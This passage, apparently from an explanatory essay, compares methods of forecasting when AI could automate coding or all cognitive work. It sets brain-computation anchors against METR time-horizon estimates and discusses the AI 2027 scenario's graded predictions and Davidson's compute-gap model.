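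This calculation is much less sensitive to its starting figure than one based on the brain. If the current horizon is off by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time, or three and a half to seven months. The whole confidence interval for Opus 4.6 covers 3.6 doublings, or about one to two years, while moving from one end of Carlsmith's range for the brain to the other shifts Cotra's forecast by 7 to 13 years. But the threshold is a guess about which abilities matter, and METR's mostly tidy software tasks may be a poor guide to when AI reaches it.

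In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Its later review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, partly because scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, had improved more slowly than expected. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and the number of researchers, the group expected the scenario's rapid takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

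The group's current model relates effective compute to the length of coding tasks that AI can do, then estimates how much automation would speed up further research. A forecaster can make that calculation without knowing how many FLOP/s the brain performs. In its February progress report, METR (2026) mentions a simpler version of the model that one of its researchers built.

Davidson's model shows how a forecaster can combine the two approaches. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson estimated that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20 percent of them, weighted by their value in 2020. In his simulations, the median time to cross that gap was three years. Once AI can do 20 percent of the tasks, a forecaster could estimate how much more compute is needed based on that system instead of the brain.

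Some forecasts still rely on estimates of the brain's computation. Davidson's original dates depend on Cotra's anchors, and *GATE* uses Carlsmith's estimate to set the computation needed for full automation. Models based on time horizons also compare AI with people, but they use how long people take to do a task, which METR can time. They don't require an estimate of how much computation the brain performs.
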